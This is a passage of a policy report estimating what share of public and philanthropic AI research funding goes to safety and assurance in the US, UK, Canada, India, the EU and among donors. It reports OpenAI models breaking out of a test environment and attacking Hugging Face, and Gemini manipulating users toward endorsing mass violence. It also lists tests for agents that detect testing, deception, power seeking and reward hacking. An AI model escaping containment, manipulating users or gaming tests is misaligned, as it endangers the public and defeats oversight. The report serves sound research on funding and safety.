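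If privacy really gained about five percentage points while the total stayed flat, the other categories must have fallen. The analysts found no such decline, so the yearly figures may be too noisy to show a trend. Suppose that 60 of each year's 100 grants were about AI. Then 2 percent of the money is about one average grant, and 5 percent is three. Even if the true share for trustworthy AI stayed at 12 percent, chance alone could easily produce figures from 4 to 20 percent in a single year. The likely range for the five-year average is narrower, at 8 to 16 percent, so that average is more reliable than any change from one year to the next.

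The result also depends on how the analysts handled projects with several aims. A new method that is both more accurate and easier to interpret might count as capability research with interpretability as a secondary aim. When the analysts included secondary and lesser aims, about 18 percent of the money went to projects at least partly concerned with trustworthy AI. That figure probably overstates spending on trustworthy AI, because it includes the whole cost of each mixed project.

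The analysts may also have put some grants in the wrong category, since they had only titles and abstracts. Robustness grants are the most likely to be misclassified, because *Safetywashing* found that some kinds of robustness improve along with ordinary accuracy. If half the robustness money paid for those kinds, the total would fall by three percentage points. If fairness and privacy are treated as a different subject, leaving only robustness and interpretability, the total is about 8 percent.

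The analysts warn that their figures are neither exact nor conclusive, but counting only programmes whose names suggest trustworthy AI would be much less accurate. NSF's programmes devoted to trustworthy AI include Fairness in Artificial Intelligence and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which supports research on keeping a system safe when parts of it learn from data. Such programmes cost about $20 million a year, or 2.5 percent of the nearly $800 million that NSF spent on AI research, so most of NSF's work on trustworthy AI must have come through general grant competitions.

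The Federation of American Scientists wants NSF to expand the specialised programmes and suggests asking every applicant for an AI grant how the project would make AI more trustworthy. The answers would help in calculating the share of funding that goes to assurance, but the question would also give applicants a reason to exaggerate their projects' contribution to it.

### DARPA and AI Forge

DARPA has funded assurance research for years. Its Explainable AI programme aimed to develop models whose reasoning people could follow, Assured Autonomy studied how to keep checking a learning system while it operates, and another programme developed defences against inputs designed to fool a model. DARPA also funds applications, such as Air Combat Evolution, in which AI learned to fly fighter jets in simulation. The budget supplement gives one figure for all of DARPA's AI research, combining assurance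 and applications.

The newest programme, AI Forge, is clearly meant for assurance. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on DARPA to work with NSF and NIST on interpretability, control and robustness to attack, and DARPA and NSF announced the resulting programme on 1 June 2026. It will give university researchers access to advanced models and computing power. DARPA's *AI Forge* says companies neglect the problems the programme covers because these lack "immediate commercial payoff". Even an administration that puts applications first has accepted that the market will leave some assurance research undone.

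AI Forge has 15 research problems, five in each area. Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on them at a workshop in January. One problem is how to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of actions. Another is how to design tests that still predict an agent's behaviour when the agent can tell it is being tested. A third is how to build a secure test environment for an agent that its operators do not trust. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face six weeks after the announcement.

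The programme also covers work beyond assurance. One problem includes developing AI that can plan and carry out scientific research, as well as finding ways to check its results. An NSF official predicted in the agency's announcement that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security.

Each AI Forge project can receive between $750,000 and $3 million for up to a year, according to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), a copy of the federal notice. Universities could respond to the notice with ideas but could not yet apply for money. Riverside Research will award the contracts to the universities, according to GovSignals, and DARPA's description of the programme gives no total budget. To reach 1 percent of what the government spent on AI research in 2025, AI Forge would have to fund 14 projects at $3 million each or 56 at $750,000 each. A one-year project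 could produce a useful prototype, but Dahm thought in 2010 that methods for verifying autonomous systems might take a decade or more to develop.

### The institute that dropped "safety" from its name

NIST houses the federal office most closely associated with AI assurance. The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that officials said the change reflected a new focus on innovation and standards. The center still tests leading models, and Paul Christiano is its head of AI safety.

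CAISI kept the same budget when its name changed. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress required at least $55 million that year for all of NIST's AI research and measurement, Federal Budget IQ reports, very close to the $54 million the administration requested.

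Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has proposed a bill that would make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew exactly what the center would need. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed in July that CAISI could use more money. He told Congress that the government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models because they could easily earn more at a company.

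CAISI's British equivalent has almost six times its funding. A larger budget would let CAISI test more models and develop better tests, but other researchers would learn little from this work if the center could not publish the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, and that no law requires companies or other agencies to act on its advice. Part of CAISI's budget also pays for assurance services rather than research.

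### The Genesis Mission and the 2027 budget

Kratsios supported more money for CAISI at the July hearing where, Kovac reports, he also discussed the $5 billion commitment to AI in government-backed science. The commitment is 500 times CAISI's annual budget, but this ratio exaggerates the imbalance. The budget tables show $4.2 billion for all federal AI research in 2025, so the $5 billion probably covers several years or includes spending that the tables put elsewhere.

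A better comparison is a single funding call from the Genesis Mission. In March 2026 the Energy Department offered $293 million to teams that would apply AI to more than 20 problems in fields such as nuclear energy and biotechnology (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). AI Forge would have to fund almost 100 projects at the maximum amount to match it. Some of these teams may well develop new ways to check their own systems, since AI should be tested before it is used in a nuclear plant, but their main purpose is to solve scientific and engineering problems.

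The administration has also asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure as part of a defence package, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Infrastructure can serve both assurance and applications, so the effect on the split between them would depend on who gets to use it. If Congress approved the full request and set aside 1 percent for assurance researchers, those researchers would have equipment worth $460 million, or 46 times CAISI's annual budget.

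Congress had not passed any of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began. A temporary law keeps spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*. The proposals for NSF funding differ widely.

| Proposal for fiscal 2027 | NSF budget | Assurance share of AI grants needed to keep the same amount |
|---|---|---|
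| Senate committee | $8.8 billion | 12% |
| House bill | $7.0 billion | 15% |
| President's request | $4.0 billion | 26% |

The last column is based on the assumptions that 12 percent of NSF's AI money now goes to assurance and that its AI spending rises and falls with its total budget. The House figure comes from COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), and the Senate figure from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, released in November. If Congress adopted the President's request, NSF would have to more than double the share of its AI money that goes to assurance to keep spending the same amount on it.

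NIST faces cuts too. The President asked for a cut of $993 million, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. That is more than half of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST for 2026. The House bill would cut NIST's research and measurement programmes by $119 million, to $725 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Congress largely ignored earlier requests to cut NIST, so the President's request is a poor guide to what the agency will get.

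### A share nobody can calculate exactly

Nobody can calculate the assurance share of all federal AI research from public documents. The budget tables sort spending by agency and technology, omit classified work, and do not separate the assurance part of a mixed project. The NSF estimate covers only one directorate, and its figures are old.

If the estimate of 10 to 15 percent applies to everything NSF spent on AI in 2025, NSF spent roughly $89 million to $134 million on assurance. Adding all of NIST's AI research brings the total to between $145 million and $189 million, or about 3.5 to 4.5 percent of federal AI research. That share is probably too low, because it leaves out DARPA and every other agency. Counting all of DARPA's AI research as assurance, which is certainly too generous, would raise the share to about 12 percent.

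Even with that generous assumption, the other agencies would have to spend about 30 percent of their AI research money on assurance for the government to reach the one third that Bengio and colleagues proposed. That is at least twice NSF's estimated share, and the other agencies mostly fund medicine, energy and defence. The federal share is therefore very likely below one third, though nobody knows the actual figure.

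The government could get a better figure with fairly little effort. It already asks agencies to estimate how much of their spending in other areas involves AI, and it publishes a separate table for communications research on advanced wireless networks. It could ask for the same kind of estimate for AI assurance, with mixed projects listed separately.

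## How other governments and philanthropic funders have divided theirs

British public spending on AI assurance is easier to trace than American spending because most of it goes to one body. The AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry DSIT, tests advanced AI models and researches ways to make them safer. In June 2025 the government set aside £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan and gave the institute £240 million of it, or 12 percent, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Canada and India have also published an amount for AI safety within a larger AI programme, about 2 percent of the total in Canada and about 0.2 percent in India.

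### One calculation for every funder

The simplest way to compare funders is to divide each one's assurance budget by the total budget of the AI programme that contains it, over the same years. If a government gives an assurance institute £50 million over five years and spends £500 million a year on AI, the institute receives £10 million a year, or 2 percent of the total. Dividing the full £50 million by one year's spending would wrongly give 10 percent.

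These shares include assurance services as well as research, because government institutes do both. Grants to outside researchers indicate research spending more clearly, but they are usually a small part of the total.

The last row of the table covers Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, and comes from its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

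| Funder | Money for assurance | Wider total | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2025 plan | £240 million for the AI Security Institute | £2 billion | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | 12% |
| United Kingdom, autumn 2026 | Another £120 million for the institute | About £700 million | Not stated | About 17% |
| United Kingdom, ARIA | £59 million for Safeguarded AI | No total for AI alone | Several years | Unknown |
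| Canada | C$50 million for a safety institute | C$2.4 billion | Mostly five years from 2024 | About 2% |
| India | ₹205 million for Safe and Trusted AI | ₹103.7 billion | Five years from 2024 | 0.2% |
| Singapore | S$50 million for a digital trust centre | S$1 billion, announced separately | Different start dates | Unknown |
| European Union | No separate total | No matching total | – | Unknown |
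| China | No separate total | No matching total | – | Unknown |
| United States, NSF and NIST only | $145 million to $189 million, a rough estimate | $4.2 billion | 2025 | 3.5% to 4.5%, probably too low |
| Founders Pledge | $763,000 for evaluation | $1.16 million in grants on AI risk | First half of 2026 | 66% |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. The £2 billion plan runs for four financial years from 2026–27, according to *Spending Review* (Barker, 2025). If the institute's £240 million covers the same years, it averages £60 million a year, slightly below the institute's own figure. HM Treasury promised another £120 million in October 2026 but did not say what period it covers (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If it covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million. Reid (2026), in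 *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls the institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models.

By the spring of 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). Its staff also study how to oversee AI systems whose aims differ from their operators', and publish Inspect, free software that other researchers use to run their own tests. The budget figures do not separate this research from testing new models. If half of the £240 million pays for routine tests, assurance research gets 6 percent of the plan instead of 12.

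The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing equipment. Adding the full amount to the assurance total would overstate it, because other researchers use the same machines. But if the institute used 5 percent of their capacity, its share would be worth £75 million, which is more than its annual budget and would not be included in the 12 percent.

The share also depends on which other AI spending is included. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI from 2026 to 2030, as DSIT announced in February 2026. If none of this overlaps with the £2 billion plan, the total is £3.6 billion and the institute's share falls to 6.7 percent. But some of the money probably overlaps, since UKRI will spend part of it on DSIT's behalf. UKRI also funds some assurance research, and counting it would raise the share again. The institute's share of all public research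 spending would be less than 0.3 percent, since the UK government expects that spending to exceed £22.6 billion a year by 2029–30. But that spending includes physics and cancer research, so this percentage is a poor guide to how Britain divides its AI money.

### What else the British plans pay for

Much of the £2 billion plan serves applications and capability research. It includes up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British AI companies, more than twice the institute's £240 million. It also pays for a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the public computing network for researchers. Barker mentions a planned fund to help public services adopt AI. The government could increase assurance's share of the plan's resources without moving any money by giving assurance researchers more time on the new machines.

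The government announced a second package in its autumn 2026 Budget. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, puts it at more than £700 million, including at least £415 million for "AI security". Most of the security money is for applying AI to other dangers rather than checking whether AI itself is safe, so security's share of the package, about 59 percent, overstates the spending on assurance.

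| Part of the "AI security" money | Amount | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI models and researching their risks |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Using AI to detect biological threats, and developing medicines against them |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in computer systems |
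| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to defend against cyber attacks |

Only the first row is clearly assurance, and it makes up 17 percent of the package. The other projects do not create ways to show that an AI system is reliable, and the agents in the Cyber Shield will themselves need assurance before anyone lets them act on important networks. But these projects may prevent a great deal of harm, including harm from people who misuse AI, so a government that wanted the safest country for its money might well choose them over more model testing.

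The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond when AI agents go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). techUK's breakdown does not list this unit. Its work sounds more like accident investigation than research, but its findings could show researchers which failures existing tests miss. Adding the £40 million to both the assurance money and the package total would raise the assurance share from 17 to about 22 percent.

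### British research grants

The institute's largest grant programme for outside researchers is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. By February 2026 it had over £27 million available and had made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Most projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million. The projects draw on fields including economics, cryptography and computational complexity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

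British taxpayers provided only part of the Alignment Project's £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* also lists Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, several charities, and public bodies from Australia and Canada among the backers. UKRI and ARIA, another British research agency, contribute too. Adding the project's total to its backers' spending on assurance would count the same money twice.

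The institute also runs a £5 million Challenge Fund, which, according to the UK government, makes grants of up to £200,000 for work on problems such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. If fully spent, the fund will support at least 25 projects. Even if the British public had paid for everything in both programmes except OpenAI's contribution, its share would have been about £26 million, well under half of what the institute receives in one year. Most of the institute's budget therefore seems to support its own staff and their work.

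ARIA funds more specialised research. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the teams in its Safeguarded AI programme, which include experts in formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. The programme began with £59 million. The original plan was for a powerful AI system to propose a solution with evidence that the solution stays within limits people have set, and for a simpler checker to reject any proposal whose evidence failed. This could suit an electricity network, where engineers can describe safe limits in numbers. The hard part is describing the world accurately enough, since a proof about a poor model of the network would not guarantee that the real network stays within those limits.

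ARIA will receive at least £1 billion under the 2025 settlement, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme is about 6 percent of £1 billion, but this is not a share of AI funding, because ARIA funds many other subjects. The programme also started before the settlement.

The AI Assurance Innovation Fund has a more commercial purpose, to help develop new methods for firms that sell independent checks. The government promised it £11 million in its 2025 assurance roadmap, less than 5 percent of the £240 million for the AI Security Institute. techUK complains that the roadmap still had no dedicated funding line after the autumn Budget, but techUK is a named partner in delivering the roadmap and so has an interest in its funding.

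Assurance firms can now also compete for contracts under a larger scheme that makes the government an early customer for British AI companies. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* values the scheme at £180 million and names the first two winners, announced in December 2026. One will help the armed forces run AI across their systems, and the other will try to make the government's computing cheaper. Neither contract is mainly for assurance. If assurance projects later won 6 percent of the scheme's money, that would be about as much as the innovation fund offers.

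### Canada, India and Singapore

Canada announced a C$2.4 billion AI package in its 2024 budget, including C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute. The institute's share is about 2 percent, a sixth of the British figure. But C$2 billion of the package was for compute, and the institute's share of the remaining C$400 million is 12.5 percent.

Either percentage could be reasonable, depending on who uses the new compute. If companies use nearly all of it to develop products, 2 percent is the better figure.

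The IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024, has a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) over five years. Safe and Trusted AI received ₹205 million (about $2.5 million) of this, or 0.2 percent. If the ₹45.6 billion for compute is excluded, the share is still only 0.35 percent. The mission's programme for developing applications received about 34 times as much as Safe and Trusted AI.

The Indian programme supports research on subjects such as bias and machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). Lower salaries mean that $2.5 million pays for more research in India than in Britain, but they also make application research cheaper, so they cannot explain why assurance gets such a small share. A better defence is that India can use methods developed elsewhere. This works for a general test of whether a model can help with a cyber attack, but less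 well for a test of whether a model gives safe medical advice in Marathi.

Singapore's figures do not show what share of its AI investment goes to assurance. In 2022 the government committed S$50 million to a Digital Trust Centre, which became the country's AI safety institute two years later. In 2024 it separately promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI. The S$50 million was not part of the S$1 billion, so it cannot be treated as a 5 percent share. The centre also studies how organisations can share data without exposing private information, which is useful well beyond AI.

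### What 30.3 percent of European calls had in common

The European Union has promised to lead the world in trustworthy AI, but its research budget does not show how much it spends on making AI trustworthy. The research organisation Eticas looked for evidence in the EU's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2020. Only 30.3 percent of the calls related to AI made "any mention of issues of trustworthiness, privacy or ethics", according to the European AI & Society Fund's *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI*, which summarises the study.

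That does not mean the EU spent 30.3 percent of its AI research money on assurance. A call could count if it mentioned privacy once, even if no project it funded developed a new way to protect privacy. Suppose the EU issued 100 calls worth €10 million each, and 30 of them mentioned ethics. If the teams funded by those 30 calls spent 5 percent of their money on ethics and the other teams spent none, the true share would be 1.5 percent. The measure could also miss calls for assurance research, such as one for better ways to prove that train software cannot fail.

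Eticas also found that over 20 percent of the AI calls were purely for developing technology, with no clear area of application. Many of these would be capability research in the terms used for British and American spending. The summary criticises the EU for promising AI that serves people while funding so much technology without a stated use. Moving that money to assurance would probably not resolve the criticism, because the summary also objects that the EU treats ethics as a separate field of study instead of building it into every call.

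This objection affects how to measure the EU's progress. If every call required applicants to consider trustworthiness, the 30.3 percent would become 100 percent, but the amount of assurance research might hardly change. If the EU ran separate calls for assurance, its assurance spending would be easy to add up. Asking applicants to state how much of their budget goes to assurance would also give a total, without separating assurance from the rest of the work. Eticas published its dataset, so researchers could start by finding out how much money went to the calls that mentioned these issues.

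The study ends before the EU's AI Act and ChatGPT, so it cannot show how the EU divides its money now. The EU AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for the most capable models, gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The office needs money for testers and lawyers, and Founders Pledge argues that it relies on outside experts for some basic duties. This money is not research funding, although enforcement could increase demand for assurance research.

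China's central government has not published its total spending on AI assurance research or a budget for a national testing institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in 2025, brings together existing universities and institutes, and much of their work would therefore appear in their own budgets. The Georgetown count that put safety at 1 percent of Chinese AI papers is the closest substitute, but it covers 2017 to 2021 and counts publications rather than spending.

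### A comparison of institute budgets

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, reported in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (September 2024) that the United States had announced less money for its AI safety institute than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore had for theirs. The American figure was at most $10 million.

The comparison was fair for the totals announced at the time, but those totals covered different periods. Canada's C$50 million over five years is C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million, which is less than the American institute received in a single year. The group acknowledged that American funding would be "middling at best" if measured annually, and it had to assume that the EU's money would last five years because nobody had given a period. On an annual basis, the headline's "far less" is true compared with Britain but not with Canada.

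Second, the group argued that the United States should have a larger institute because it invests far more in AI than the other countries. This makes sense if the institute's work grows with the number of powerful models American companies release. But the group compared the institute's public budget with private investment. That comparison leaves out what companies spend on their own assurance and what agencies such as NSF give to university researchers, so it cannot show how the country divides its AI research money.

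If Britain's AI Security Institute finds a dangerous flaw in an American model and the developer fixes it, users everywhere benefit. Such spillovers discourage companies from funding assurance, and they also give governments a reason to wait for each other to fund it. Governments can share the cost by pooling money, as Australian and Canadian bodies did by backing the Alignment Project.

### What donors pay for

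Philanthropic funders have much smaller budgets than governments overall, but some spend comparable amounts on assurance research. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in one call for proposals, slightly more than the Alignment Project's total funding a year later. Around the same time Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects. These figures do not show what share of its budget either donor spends on assurance, because both also fund other work and neither figure is an annual total.

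Founders Pledge works on a far smaller scale but lists each of its grants. It directed about $1.16 million to five projects in the first half of 2026.

| Recipient | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether models manipulate people |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | Measures of manipulation for the EU AI Office |
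| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and publicity to defend Britain's work on AI safety |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of comparable test results |

Three of these grants support better evaluation and add up to $763,000, or 66 percent of the total. All the grants were meant to reduce AI risk, and a fund for global catastrophic risks would not normally pay for an application such as a tool to detect railway faults. The 66 percent share therefore does not show that the charity values assurance more than a government does.

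The FAR.AI grant shows what a donor can add. FAR.AI's researchers found that Google's Gemini model would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused a direct request to do so. Google then developed its own tests for manipulation, and Gemini's compliance on those topics fell by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge says Google is the only major developer whose published safety framework treats manipulation as a capability to track, so outside researchers had a reason to study it before most developers or regulators did.

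Donors can also pay for work that benefits many institutions a little. The EvalEval Coalition developed a common format for recording test results, because two teams can test the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores if their methods differ. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, has adopted the format. A $63,000 grant will pay for a dashboard that lets anyone compare results. A single agency might not find the dashboard worth its time to build, but it could save time for every agency that uses it.

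Political campaigning is harder for a government institute to pay for. Founders Pledge argued that support for the AI Security Institute had weakened and that ministers could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build, so it paid a think tank $100,000 to defend Britain's safety work in public. A few months later, the government gave the institute another £120 million. The campaign may have helped, but the charity may also have overestimated the danger, and the July attack on Hugging Face could have changed ministers' minds. The grant did not fund assurance research, though it could have protected far more than $100,000 worth of it.

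### Relying on a few donors

Work that governments leave to donors can end suddenly if a donor changes priorities or runs out of money. The FTX Future Fund, which had supported AI safety among other causes, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Researchers who had planned their work around its grants had to find other money or stop.

Suppose independent assurance researchers receive $100 million a year, with $60 million from one donor, $30 million from the government and $10 million from everyone else. If the main donor halves its giving, the government has to double its own to keep the total the same. A new government programme usually takes longer to set up than a donor takes to cut its giving, and a research team that breaks up may not re-form when the money returns.

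Dependence can also narrow what researchers study. If one foundation provides most of the grants, applicants have good reason to propose what its staff consider important, even if they think another problem matters more. The foundation may choose well, and a specialist donor probably understands the field better than most government officials. But if its staff overlook a problem, few other funders can correct the mistake.

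Company money can help reduce this dependence, but it brings conflicts of interest. The AI Security Institute tests OpenAI's models and also runs the Alignment Project, which OpenAI helps fund. OpenAI says its contribution does not influence which projects are chosen. The Alignment Project could also survive without OpenAI's money, since more than £21 million would remain. The conflict would be more serious if the institute needed that money to pay the people who test OpenAI's models.

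The Alignment Project's mix of governments, companies and charities protects it against the loss of any one backer. Having several backers does less to broaden the choice of research, because all the money goes through the institute's selection process. If the institute rejects a proposal, the researcher cannot ask OpenAI or Schmidt Sciences to reconsider it within the same fund. Separate grant programmes cost more to run and may fund overlapping projects, but they give an unusual idea more than one chance of support.

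## Whether more money would produce more assurance

Every argument for a larger assurance budget depends on funders being able to turn the money into better methods. They might not be able to if there are too few skilled researchers to hire, or if researchers cannot get the chips and advanced models they need. More money could also lead only to more failed attempts, because nobody knows how to approach some of the problems. Each of these limits has a different remedy, so a funder needs to know which one applies.

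### What runs out first

Some people in the field think the main shortage is of researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, and that there are many more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A donor that advertises for people to start new projects can probably fund more good projects than it is being offered.

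If qualified researchers are scarce, new money goes partly into higher pay. Suppose 1,000 people can do assurance research and earn $200,000 each. If funders double the total to $400 million but only 100 more qualified people can join in the first year, average pay rises to about $364,000 while the amount of research rises by at most a tenth. The extra money should buy more research in later years, because higher pay attracts students and draws people away from capability research. The current shortage of researchers is therefore partly a result of low funding in earlier years.

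Funders can buy chips faster than they can train people, but a university cannot buy access to a model that its developer keeps private. According to Business Today, OpenAI said leading developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models. Some funders offer access as well as cash. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists cloud computing and credits for using commercial models among the benefits for grant winners. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for research on models that anyone can download. Such credits are very useful to someone who already has an idea and a salary, but they don't pay for another researcher.

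Other work needs far more money. Resolution, a new safety organisation, says its research requires a big organisation with lots of compute. It raised $160 million within a couple of months and had almost 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. That is more than $5 million per employee, so much of the money must be for compute or later hiring.

A funder can pay for many different attempts at a problem that nobody knows how to solve. The Alignment Project's first grants went to economists studying how rules and incentives could control AI, and to Stanford researchers trying to make the results of training more predictable. If each of 60 projects had an independent 2 percent chance of a breakthrough, the chance of at least one would be about 70 percent. Doubling the money to fund another 60 would raise it only to 91 percent. The projects also need to differ from one another,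 because adding more would hardly help if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption.

### What 53 experts thought $10 million would buy

For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to judge which areas of AI reliability and security research deserved more money. Fifty-three answered between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of the respondents worked at universities, and most of the others worked at companies or non-profits.

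The list had 105 research areas, and respondents rated the ones they knew. To score importance, they marked from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. To score tractability, they marked how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers then multiplied the two average scores. The table shows the five highest-ranked areas, followed by three that respondents considered important but hard to advance with $10 million.

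| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 |
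| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |
| Protecting the supply chain for AI systems | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 |
| Controlling access to AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |

O'Brien and colleagues advise funders with less than $10 million to support independent tests for dangerous abilities, tools for supervising AI, and test environments in which many agents interact. They recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years to secure AI systems and infrastructure. They also want funders to train more researchers and subsidise access to advanced models. Of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous abilities, five volunteered that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle.

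The tractability question is useful because, like the marginal rule, it concerns additional money. But the researchers recruited respondents mainly from people who had published in these areas, who have an interest in saying that their field could use $10 million. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales.

The exact ranking is also unreliable, because few people rated each area. Only three scored the tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. If one of them had given a tractability score one point lower, that area would have fallen from second place to fifth. The general preference for practical testing over theory is more reliable, though the answers predate most of the AI agents in use today.

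The survey is also a poor guide to very large budgets. Thirteen of the 15 areas it lists as most promising average at least 4 on both scales, and giving each $10 million would cost $130 million over two years. Applying the one-third benchmark to Anthropic's research compute alone would cost nearly $2 billion in six months, and nobody asked the respondents what they could do with that much money.

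### Eight hundred applications for 60 grants

Grant applications are another sign of how much good work lacks money. The Alignment Project received more than 800 in its first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7 percent of all applications and 59 percent of the shortlist.

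The 7 percent figure may exaggerate how short of money good projects are, because many applications may have been weak. The institute rejected about 700 after checking criteria such as relevance, feasibility and the team's ability. The 41 projects that were shortlisted but not funded are better evidence of a shortage, though some probably did not deserve a grant. Funding them all at the average grant of about £450,000 would have cost roughly £18 million. OpenAI said its contribution increased the number of vetted projects that the programme could support, which suggests that money, as well as quality, limited the number of grants.

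When the institute announced the grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August it had said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. An economist who had planned to move into alignment research might well have gone back to other work.

### Research by AI agents

AI agents could ease the shortage of researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could find ways to train ten known faults out of models in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The study appears on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's narrower title fits the evidence better.

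| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised to defeat its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
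| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of success instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each fault, some agents first surveyed earlier research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted the code to an automatic monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent used the score to choose its next method. Agents could not copy answers from a stronger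 model or see the test questions.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's result on a test from 60 to 80 percent closed half the gap to a perfect result. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which favors methods that work on all of them. A method that closed 64 percent of the gap on one test and 4 percent on another would score 16 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 34 percent.

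For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on another test the agents had not known about. The methods the researchers selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. That version scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the score covered only the ten faults, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

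The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

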